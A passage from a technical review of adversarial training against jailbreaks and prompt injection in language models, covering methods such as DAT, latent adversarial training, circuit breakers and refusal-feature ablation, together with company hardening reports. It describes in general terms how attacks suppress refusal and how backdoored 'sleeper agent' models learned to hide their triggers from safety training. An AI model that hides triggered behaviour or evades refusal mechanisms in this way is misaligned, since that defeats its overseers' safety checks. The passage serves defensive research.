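| Paraphrases and embeddings, separately | 22.5% | 10% | 2.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 15% | 12.5% | 0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 56.4% |

Training on GCG alone or on paraphrases alone nearly eliminated failures under the attack used in training but left many under the other. Combining paraphrases with embedding changes reduced failures under both attacks, and under several attacks that training didn't include. With 40 requests, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

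As with images, the training attacks have to be updated as the model changes. Generating them all in advance against the original model raised the any-attack figure on Llama-3-8B from 25% to 52.5%.

### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues argue that these methods address only one of two sources of error. The first is the failure to find the worst change near a training prompt, which better attacks can reduce. The second is that the training prompts don't represent the prompts people could write. A model might resist a long, optimised attack string but answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. Such rewordings work because training included nothing like them, not because they exploit a quirk of one network.

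In practice, the min-max objective averages over only a few hundred or a few thousand training prompts. A stronger search for δ does not make up for prompts missing from that set.

#### Generating the missing prompts

Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training or DAT, generates new prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes a reply to a given prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in any missing part of a text, so it can also start with a harmful reply and write prompts likely to have produced it. The training objective is:

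E_(h from a list of harmful replies) E_(x from the diffusion model, given h) [ max_δ L(x + δ, h, r) ] + λ · KL

L is the refusal and harmful-reply part of the loss above, and the embedding attack is the one from CAT. KL measures how far the model's answers to ordinary prompts have drifted from those of the original model, and λ sets how strongly training penalises that drift.

For each harmful reply, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model, 1,600 in all. They then tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests from a different collection:

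| Llama-3-8B, training | GCG | PAIR | Many random variations | Plain request | Diffusion attack | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
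| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

With DAT, at least one attack worked for 36% of requests, less than half the figure for MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, the figures were 18% for DAT and 75% for MixAT. The model trained on diffusion prompts without embedding attacks resisted the diffusion attack but failed against many random variations of a request, while CAT did the opposite. This supports the argument that there are two separate errors.

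#### How much of the gain is general?

Nearly all of DAT's advantage comes from the test's diffusion attack, which uses the same method that generated DAT's training prompts. DAT is no better overall on the other four attacks. The share of requests broken by at least one of those four must lie between 8% and 18% for DAT, 13% and 17% for CAT, and 4% and 10% for MixAT.

Hu and colleagues regard the diffusion prompts as a sample of natural language instead of one more kind of attack. They cite as evidence that prompts found for one model often work on others, while GCG's rarely do. At equal compliance on harmless requests, a model trained on the 16 best prompts per reply resisted the diffusion attack 78% of the time, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 worst. But the main comparison doesn't include past-tense requests or translations, the failures that motivated the method. Either would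 have been a more independent test.

A theorem offers some support. Suppose the loss on any example is at most M in size, and let τ be the average distance between the real and generated prompts for a given reply, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average worst-case loss on real prompts then differs from the one on generated prompts by at most:

2Mτ

With M = 5 and τ = 0.1, the difference is at most 1. But nobody can measure τ for real prompts, and the log-probabilities in this loss have no natural bound. The theorem also concerns an average over naturally occurring prompts, whereas an attacker can deliberately pick a rare one.

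### Refusing harmless requests

Llama-3-8B answered 66% of harmless requests before adversarial training and about 46% after training with DAT, CAT or MixAT. The starting figure depends on how researchers score the replies. *MixAT* reports 98% for the same original model and 40% after MixAT training, a larger drop.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem because, as Xhonneux and colleagues point out, researchers often test knowledge without the chat template (the standard formatting that marks a user's message) but test safety with it. An R2D2 model looked useful without the template and robust with it, but was not both in either format.

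Part of the cause was that the training requests were mostly phrased as commands. The R2D2 model refused a command to tell a story but complied when the request was a polite question. Rephrasing a harmful request the same way also got it to comply. The model had learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, which made it less useful and less safe.

This resembles the misleading backgrounds in Waterbirds. If nearly every command in the safety data is harmful, the command form predicts that refusal is correct. More varied harmless examples should therefore help, and a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model may help too. When Hu and colleagues tuned DAT to keep compliance close to the original level, it was still about as robust to the diffusion attack as earlier methods were at lower compliance.

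### When people write the attacks

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research tried adversarial training with human attackers who could write anything. They wanted a system that could continue a story without injuring any character. A language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any sentence it judged to describe an injury. The researchers counted a failure when the classifier let an injury through.

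After initial training on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, they ran three rounds of attack and retraining:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these examples, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

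The time a contractor needed to find a new failure roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures also seemed milder, with more implied injuries and fewer explicit ones, but only one researcher judged this, using ten examples per classifier.

The classifier was still far from reliable under attack. Researchers on the team, who used different tactics from the contractors, found more blatant failures. Examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so training had missed most of the remaining weaknesses rather than created them.

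Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary story excerpts, where the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after. It missed so few because the researchers set a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. These rejections did little harm because the generator could propose another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be far less useful. The classifier was also small by later standards, and some of its failures probably occurred because it couldn't interpret the text correctly.

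### When training hides the behaviour

Adversarial training can also make a bad behaviour harder to find without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to do something harmful. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

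Adversarial training can fail to remove a backdoor when the attack finds prompts that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself. Training penalises the harmful behaviour on those prompts, and a model can lower that loss either by dropping the behaviour or by restricting it to the exact trigger. The training data don't distinguish between the two. Either way, the attack then finds nothing, so the model looks safe even if the trigger still works. Networks that collapse under FGSM training also look robust, because they still resist the attack used to train them.

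The experiment mainly shows that a failed search is weak evidence of safety when the behaviour depends on a rare, specific input. It doesn't show how often such failures would happen in practice. The researchers inserted the behaviour deliberately, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training produces hidden triggers. It also doesn't show that adversarial training fails against a trigger that the attack does find.

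### Adversarial training in deployed models

Most published results on deployed models concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or web page. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might read an email containing instructions to forward private messages.

Prompt injection is closer to image classification than jailbreaking is, in that there is a clear correct answer. The model should respond as it would have without the injected text. Developers can also mark text from untrusted sources, so a model can be trained to ignore instructions in that text without becoming more suspicious of its user.

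#### Gemini

The most detailed company report is *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind. They used three automated attacks to find injections that made Gemini leak private information, then generated many thousands more from these. They trained Gemini 2.5 on the injections to follow the user's request rather than the injected instructions.

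They first tried 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, involving tools that the adversarial training had left out. These worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then ran the attacks again, this time optimising against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives success rates for Gemini 2.0, followed by Gemini 2.5:

| Attack | Email tool, used in training | Calendar tool, left out of training |
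|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Beam search, which assembles random-looking tokens, almost stopped working, even with the unfamiliar tool. But TAP, which writes natural language, still succeeded nearly every time with that tool. Tests using only the old injections would have greatly overestimated the protection.

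Training and testing used the same three attack algorithms, so even these results don't measure resistance to new attacks. The two Gemini versions also differ in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's better instruction-following may have made the natural-language attacks more effective.

A simple warning in the prompt not to reveal private information protected against TAP with the calendar tool better than adversarial training did. The warning reduced TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues found that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss of general ability, but concluded that it isn't sufficient by itself.

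#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent, rewarding it for successful attempts. The attacker can test an injection in a simulator, see how the agent reasons and acts, and revise the injection before a final attempt. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that worked and released the new version to all users. The company gave no success rates, and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

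OpenAI later published figures for a newer attacking model, GPT-Red, which trains alongside the models that defend against it. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. An early version found a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the same attack works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop shows that OpenAI could largely fix a weakness after finding it, but not how well its models resist unfamiliar attacks, because the company feeds GPT-Red's discoveries into training.

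Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding its Claude models for ignoring injections in simulated web pages. It tested a browser agent against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% of the time with added safeguards, including classifiers that scan untrusted text.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the later Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Training doesn't fully explain the browser result, because Anthropic also surrounds its models with other defences.

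#### Attacks left out of training

Research on open models gives better evidence about unfamiliar attacks. In *ToolHazard* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on three injection strategies and tested it on three others. The success rate of the unseen strategies fell from 37.2% to 26.9%. Training on all six reduced it only a little further, to 25.5%. Training on the first three therefore gave most of the protection that training on all six did, but that protection was limited.

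Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, achieved a much larger reduction. They trained on injections from PAIR, choosing the best of 240 candidates, and tested against stronger attacks that adapt to the defended model. When the attacker had 800 attempts per task, the strongest attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, the previous leading defence among open models. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rates were 13.3% against SecPO and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The SecPO model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability.

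Part of the improvement came from a new loss. Meta-SecAlign trains on pairs of replies, a good one, g, that ignores the injection and a bad one, b, that obeys it. Its loss also keeps the model close to the original model's behaviour on the injected prompt, which is exactly the behaviour that training should change. SecPO compares the model with the original model's behaviour on the clean prompt instead:

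loss = −log σ( β·log[ π(g | injected) / π₀(g | clean) ] − β·log[ π(b | injected) / π₀(b | clean) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The change makes training concentrate on injections that work. Suppose β is 0.1 and an injection raises the log-probability of the bad reply by 20 relative to the good one. At the start of training, the older loss gives this example a weight of 0.5, the same as it gives an injection with no effect, while SecPO gives it a weight of about 0.88.

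Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and that the new loss reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. So training on one attack can protect against stronger ones it didn't include. In the main tests, however, the attacker can't see the model's parameters, and the system is assumed to label untrusted text correctly. The results may not carry over to jailbreaks, because those come from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

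## Why are representation-level defences proposed as substitutes?

Researchers propose defences that train, constrain or read a model's representations mainly because nobody can list every input that makes a model fail, while its internal states may be easier to search or control. Of their four arguments, the clearest for replacing adversarial training is the claim that every attack has to pass through the same harmful representation. The second, that failures are easier to cause from inside the model, supports keeping adversarial training but attacking internal states instead of inputs. The third, a bound based on how much features vary, supports adding a penalty to adversarial training. The fourth, based on causal features, could justify replacing some adversarial training, but only if developers had a reliable way to find those features.

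### Some failures are easier to cause from the inside

Adversarial training can only fix failures that its attack finds. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses an extreme case described by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. RSA-2048 is a very large number, published as a mathematical challenge, whose two prime factors nobody had found when Hubinger wrote. A model might behave well unless its input contains those primes. The attack can't construct such an input without factoring the number, so the failure never comes up in training. But somebody might publish the primes after the model is in use. The same problem arises whenever it is easier to check an input for some property than to construct an input that has it.

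Christiano's remedy, relaxed adversarial training, lets the adversary describe an input without producing it. The description, called a pseudo-input, might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The adversary should be able to find a pseudo-input that makes the model misbehave, if one exists, and a good model should be able to behave well on all of them. "An input that makes the model do harm" fails the second test, because no model could pass it. Hubinger therefore weights each description α by how likely a matching input is to turn up in use:

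penalty = max_α P(α) · P(model misbehaves | α)

If the factors had a 1% chance of appearing and the model would certainly misbehave when they did, the penalty would be 0.01. But nobody can run the model on an input that doesn't exist yet, so researchers have to estimate the probability of misbehaviour by studying the model's internals. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without much better tools for studying them.

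In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) proposed a more direct version, in which the adversary changes the model's activations. A model that reacts to the factors of RSA-2048 presumably has some internal switch that records whether it has seen them. An adversary could flip the switch without knowing the factors, and training could then teach the model to behave well anyway.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested this idea by training image and language models against changes to their activations. They hoped this would protect the models from inputs that nobody had foreseen, though they didn't expect real attackers to have access to the activations.

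A short calculation shows when this should work. Let f be the part of the network that computes the representation and g the part that turns it into an answer. Take a training input x with label y, and an unfamiliar input x′ with the same label. If their representations are no more than ε apart, then:

L(g(f(x′)), y) ≤ max_(‖δ‖≤ε) L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The right-hand side is the worst loss that a change of size ε to the representation can cause. If training makes it small, the loss on x′ is also small, however the attacker made x′. The argument fails if the unfamiliar input x′ shifts the representation by more than ε, or if the attack used in training doesn't find the worst δ.

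#### States that no input produces

An adversary that edits a model's activations can also create states that never occur in use. Suppose one hidden unit computes max(0, s) and another computes max(0, −s), where s depends on the input. At most one can be positive. The adversary can set both to 1, and the model then has to learn to handle an impossible case, which may make it worse at handling real ones. Casper and colleagues kept the altered activations within the range of values in the current batch. This excludes extreme values but not impossible combinations, since the two units can each reach 1 on different inputs.

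Casper and colleagues attribute the method's potential to the extra states, because a wider search may cover failures that an input attack misses. It is unclear how many of these states are irrelevant. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that some simple networks have outputs that no input can produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) shows that steering a language model (adding a chosen vector to its activations) almost always produces a state that no prompt reproduces exactly.

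The steering result is weaker evidence against latent training than it appears. Prompts are discrete and activations are treated as continuous, so even a minute random change to the activations would nearly always give a state that no prompt can produce. The important question is whether some prompt comes close enough to cause the same behaviour, which the paper leaves to future work. Developers can't answer it by trying prompts, because there are far too many. In the RSA-2048 example, a prompt that produces the dangerous state exists, but nobody can write it.

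The adversary also needs limits. If it could change the last layer freely, it could force the model to output any forbidden word, and training couldn't prevent this. Jermyn suggested keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it alter only a fraction of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10%, and capping the size of each change. But a reader of the post pointed out that a cap could stop the adversary from triggering the behaviour. If the relevant activation is tiny without the factors and very large with them, a small change to it won't be enough. Raising it indirectly, through many small changes to earlier activations, might be as hard as factoring the number.

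The cap is also hard to choose in practice. A person can look at an image and see what a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows, but Casper and colleagues found the size of a latent perturbation hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

Latent adversarial training has been described as conceptually the same as ordinary adversarial training, and it has the same two weak points: the perturbation set may leave out the relevant changes, and the attack algorithm may miss the worst one. This argument therefore supports moving adversarial training into the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al., 2024) similarly presents its version as an addition to existing methods.

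### Does every attack use the same harmful representation?

Zou, Phan and colleagues propose a replacement for adversarial training in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They argue that adversarial training removes vulnerabilities to particular attacks but leaves the model able to produce harmful output. Their method, circuit breaking, disrupts the representations from which a language model generates that output. They call these representations "independent of any attack capable of eliciting" the output. If that is right, developers need a good collection of harmful outputs but don't have to predict the prompts that would elicit them. Some of the training examples consist of a harmful reply with the user's request removed.

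The argument has three premises:

- The model can still produce harmful replies after ordinary safety training, so there is a representation to disrupt. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted abilities without removing them.
- Different attacks that lead to the same harmful reply use the same representation, or at least share the part that the defence disrupts.
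- The training examples produce that representation. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the defence largely depends on how precisely they do.

Zou and colleagues add that a language model writes its reply one token at a time, and an attacker has to keep control throughout. If a defence had a 5% chance of interrupting a harmful reply at each of 100 tokens, and these chances were independent, only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of harmful replies would be completed. The chances are probably not independent, though, because an attack that avoids the disrupted representation at one token may well avoid it at all of them.

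The second premise can't be literally true. A language model computes each activation from all of the preceding text, including the attack, so two attacks that produce the same reply will generally produce somewhat different activations. A weaker, more plausible version is that the representation under attack a is roughly u + v_a, where u is a shared component linked to the harmful content and v_a depends on the attack. Disrupting u would stop every attack that uses it, but not an attack that gets the same reply without u, for example by leading the model to treat dangerous instructions as a routine chemistry exercise.

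Harmful outputs also vary more than the argument implies. A model can give the same dangerous instructions in another language, in code or as dialogue in a story, so the defence has to generalise across outputs much as adversarial training has to generalise across prompts. This may be easier, because the output has to contain the harmful information, while the prompt can be almost anything.

Results in the same paper suggest that the attack does matter. On the Mistral-7B model, circuit breaking reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts, from 93.4% to 0.0%. It reduced PAIR's success rate only from 69.5% to 23.3%, about a third of the original rate. If both attacks relied on one representation and the defence disrupted it, their success rates should have fallen by similar proportions. But the gap could also arise because PAIR rewrites the request, which may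 elicit different replies, some of them milder or unlike the training examples.

A more direct test would be to choose a harmful reply and have an attacker search for prompts that produce it while keeping the activations far from those in the training examples. If the search succeeded, the second premise would be false for that model. The developer could then train on the new prompts, but that would be adversarial training again, with an attack aimed at the representation.

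### Stable features limit the damage from new attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a mathematical reason to pay attention to representations. They divide a classifier into a feature extractor h, which computes a representation, and a final classifier g. S is the perturbation set used in training, and T is a larger set, containing S, that the attacker uses. The variation of the features over T is the largest distance between the representations of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

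V(h, T) = E_x [ max_(x₁,x₂∈T(x)) ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then:

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ is the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two representations, and ρ is the most the loss can change per unit change in g's output. Both must be finite. The worst change in S and the worst change in T both belong to T, so their representations are on average at most V(h, T) apart. Applying g multiplies that distance by at most σ, and applying the loss multiplies the result by at most ρ.

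In the main experiments, h is the whole network up to its class scores and g leaves them unchanged, so σ = 1. For the usual classification loss, ρ is at most √2, or about 1.41. If a network has an average worst-case loss of 0.5 on the training perturbations and a variation of 0.3 over T, its loss over T is therefore at most 0.5 + 1.41 × 0.3 ≈ 0.92.

#### From known to unknown perturbations

A developer who doesn't know T can't measure V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function s, an increasing function that approaches zero as the variation does and satisfies:

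V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

This must hold for every feature extractor the chosen kind of network can implement. If such a function exists, reducing variation over the known set S also tightens the bound for T, even if the developer knows nothing else about T.

Dai and colleagues proved that, for linear features and norm-limited perturbations, an expansion function exists and is a constant multiple, provided that the features don't respond vastly more strongly to some directions than to others. For example, S could contain ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, and T could also contain ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, which are the usual limits for CIFAR-10. S then includes every change with an ℓ2 length of up to 8/255, and 0.5 is about 16 times that, so linear features can vary at most about 16 times as much over T as over S.

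At the other extreme, if S contains only the unaltered image, V(h, S) is zero for every network, so it gives no information about T. The argument therefore works only if S includes some perturbations.

Deep networks have no general guarantee, because their features could be almost constant throughout S and change abruptly just outside it. Dai and colleagues measured the variation of 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each training norm, and drew the lowest straight line through the origin that lay above all the points. The line describes the networks and the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks they measured, and may not hold for others.

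The bound suggests a training penalty, called variation regularisation:

max_(x′∈S) L(g(h(x′)), y) + λ · max_(x′,x″∈S) ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. For the second, PGD finds two permitted versions of the image whose representations are as far apart as possible, and λ sets how heavily training penalises the distance between them. Unlike in TRADES, neither version has to be the original image.

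The developer still needs the first term, because the bound limits only the difference between two losses. A network that computed the same features for every image would have no variation and no gap, but would be useless. Even with the first term, the penalty can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Adding it to a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ changes lowered that accuracy from 82.8% to 72.9%, while raising accuracy from 2.5% to 12.6% against an attacker who could also choose larger ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, warping or recolouring. The argument therefore supports using the penalty to supplement adversarial training, with the same perturbation set.

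### Causes should hold up when correlations fail

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) argues that a model that relies on the causes of an outcome should withstand many of the dataset shifts and attacks that break ordinary correlations.

One example is a system that predicts whether people will repay a loan. A person's debt and address may both help predict repayment. Paying off debt probably makes repayment more likely, but moving to a richer neighbourhood probably doesn't. If applicants learned how the system worked, they could move house to improve their scores, and address would become a worse predictor. A system that used only causal features such as debt would be unaffected by these moves, and its designers wouldn't have to predict where people would move.

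Schölkopf and colleagues express the general aim as a min-max problem:

min_g max_(P∈𝒫) E_P[ loss(Y, g(X)) ]

Here g is the whole predictor, X is its input, Y is the correct answer, and 𝒫 contains every distribution that a chosen set of interventions could produce. An intervention changes one of the causes or the way one variable affects another. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, with whole environments in place of perturbations to single images. Schölkopf and colleagues list adversarial training as one approach to the problem, with attacks as the interventions.

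The link to small perturbations depends on where the labels come from. If people labelled a set of photographs, each image caused its label through human judgement. A network that reproduced that judgement exactly would ignore any change that people ignore. Real networks only approximate it, and Schölkopf and colleagues note that attacks may still exploit errors in the approximation. For example, a network that recognises birds only by their shape is unaffected by a change of background, but an attacker may be able to alter what the network computes as the shape.

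#### Why the data don't reveal the causes

Different causal processes can produce the same dataset. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits. If a researcher gives a writer a list of labels and asks for matching digits, the label causes the image. If the researcher instead gives a person existing images to label, the image causes the label. A network trained on the resulting pairs cannot distinguish between the two processes.

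For images, the developer also has to find the variables in the first place, since a photograph is a list of pixel values and not a list of objects and properties. Without further assumptions, infinitely many sets of hidden variables explain the same data equally well. Take two independent quantities, shape s₁ and colour s₂, each following a standard normal distribution. The mixtures

(s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2

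are also independent and follow the same distribution. A model that treated these mixtures as the real factors could reproduce the images just as well as one that separated shape from colour.

Images that differ only in colour would help, because a change in colour would affect one true factor but both mixtures. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore look to interventions and to data from several environments. But the factors a model can separate depend on which changes appear in the data. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) points out that interventional data are scarce because interventions are often difficult to perform.

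If training omits some possible environments, the extra error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. If Waterbirds always showed water birds on water, for instance, training would not favour the bird over the background as a cue. The protection thus depends on the environments in the training data, much as the protection from adversarial training depends on the perturbation set.

When developers already know which features are causal, as they might for loans, they can leave out the others and protect the model against changes in them without training on attacks. For photographs and text, the features have to be learned, and the learned features may themselves be vulnerable to attack. *Specify Robust Causal Representation from Mixed Observations* (2023) therefore combines the two approaches by adding adversarial perturbations to the learned causal representation during training.

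## How do representation-level defences work?

Some representation-level defences retrain the model, and others add an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Latent adversarial training and refusal-feature adversarial training alter the activations during training and teach the model to behave well despite the changes. Representation rerouting trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces the activations it used to. An activation probe leaves the model unchanged but can stop a reply when it classifies the activations as harmful.

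### Latent adversarial training

As before, f is the part of the network that computes the representation and g is the rest. The developer can place the cut between them at any layer. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input, before f:

min_θ E[ max_(‖δ‖≤ε) L(g(f(x + δ)), y) ]

Latent adversarial training changes the representation, after f:

min_θ E[ max_(‖δ‖≤ε) L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

This is still adversarial training, except that δ is applied inside the model instead of to the input. If the cut comes before the first layer, f does nothing and the two formulas are identical. CAT, the embedding attack described earlier, puts the cut just after the model converts tokens into embeddings.

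In the version that Casper and colleagues tested, a training step goes like this:

1. Run a batch of examples through f and record the activations.
2. Use PGD to find a change δ to each example's activations that raises the loss, within the limit ε and the range of values seen in the batch.
3. Compute the loss on the altered activations, using the correct labels, and update the parameters of both f and g to lower it.

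The attack can reuse f(x), because δ doesn't affect it. Each PGD step therefore only has to run the layers after the cut.

In the third step, f can lower the loss just by making its activations larger, a problem that Goodfellow and colleagues noticed.

#### Choosing the layer and the limit

The same numerical limit allows different perturbations when applied to f's inputs and to its activations. Suppose f produces two activations by multiplying the first input value by 10 and the second by 0.1. An attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.1 can change the first activation by up to 1 and the second by up to 0.01. Latent training with a limit of 0.1 per activation therefore covers changes to the first activation only a tenth as large as the attacker can cause, and changes to the second ten times as large.

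Casper and colleagues tried measuring each activation's change relative to its normal variation, which should reduce this mismatch, but found no clear difference in results.

The researchers chose the layer by trying several and comparing accuracy with and without attacks. The best choice was late in an image classifier, just before the final averaging step, but early in a text classifier (layer 3 of 24) and in Llama-2-7B-chat (layer 4 of 32). In Llama-2-7B-chat, changing the residual stream, the running list of activations to which each layer adds its output, worked best. No rule predicts the right layer for a new model. The search also needs some attacks to measure robustness, so the method still depends partly on known attacks.

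Hu and colleagues set no size limit on their embedding attack and restricted only the number of attack steps. This leaves one fewer setting to tune, but the perturbation set has no simple description because it contains whatever the attack can reach in those steps.

#### Aiming at a particular failure

An attack that only raises the loss on the correct reply can succeed by making a language model write nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead aimed the attack at specific harmful replies. Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal r and a harmful reply h. The attack chooses δ to minimise:

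−log p(h | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − p(r | f(x) + δ))

This makes the harmful reply more likely and the refusal less likely. With δ held fixed, the model then trains to minimise the same expression with the replies swapped:

−log p(r | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − p(h | f(x) + δ)) + loss on harmless conversations

The last term uses unaltered activations. It either trains the model on helpful replies or penalises it for deviating from the original model's predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the penalty generally preserved the model's abilities better.

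Unless the developer sets a cutoff, simply minimising log p(h) would keep rewarding the model for making an already unlikely harmful reply even less likely, because log p(h) has no lower bound. For a harmful reply of one token, log p falls from −4.6 to −9.2 as the token's probability p drops from 0.01 to 0.0001. The form log(1 − p) avoids this problem. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, −log(1 − p) falls from 0.69 to 0.01, so lowering p further can reduce it by only another 0.01.

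The attack changes activations only at the request's tokens, because the attack and the model train on different replies. Changing activations at several layers usually worked better than changing them at one. For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues changed activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and also attacked the embeddings.

Sheshadri and colleagues applied the same idea to backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. The attack searches for changes to the model's activations that make it prefer a harmful reply to a harmless one, so the developer needs examples of harmful text but doesn't need to know the trigger. This works only if the altered activations set off the same internal mechanism as the trigger. They hypothesise that their method removes such mechanisms, but say that their results don't confirm it.

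Unlike the untargeted version, targeting requires the developer to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like. Both versions need careful tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the data, the layers and the size limit strongly influenced the results, and that training was stable only if they mixed in ordinary fine-tuning and handled numerical errors. Their models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

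### Refusal-feature adversarial training

Latent adversarial training searches for a harmful change to the activations at every step. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) replaces this search with a formula. It builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a language model refuses.

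To find this direction at a given layer, Yu and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of many harmful and harmless requests. They then subtracted one average from the other:

v = average over harmful requests − average over harmless requests

Let v̂ be v rescaled to length 1. An activation a has the component v̂·a along this direction, and m is the average of that component over harmless requests. The following change, called refusal-feature ablation, gives a harmful request the typical harmless value:

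a′ = a − (v̂·a)v̂ + m·v̂

Suppose v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), m = 1 and a harmful request has the activations (5, 5). Its component along v̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The formula gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2), whose component along v̂ is 1. The component at right angles to v̂ is 1 before and after. The model therefore loses its main sign that the request is harmful but keeps the rest of the information about it.

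#### Why one direction might stand in for many attacks

Yu and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks do something similar. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks against three models and measured how the successful ones changed the activations. The average shift pointed away from the refusal direction far more consistently than expected by chance.

They then reran the successful jailbreaks, but reset the component along v̂ to its average for the original, undisguised requests. This made all four attacks much less effective. The result is good evidence that these attacks work largely by suppressing the refusal feature, though it doesn't show that every attack has to work this way.

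The evidence that ablation approximates the worst possible change is much weaker. Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, and refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. But random changes are very poor attacks when there are thousands of activations, for the same reason that random noise barely affects the "cat" classifier, so a comparison with PGD would have been a harder test.

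#### The training procedure

The method, called ReFAT, has this loss for a harmful request x with refusal r:

−q · log p(r | x, feature removed) − (1 − q) · log p(r | x)

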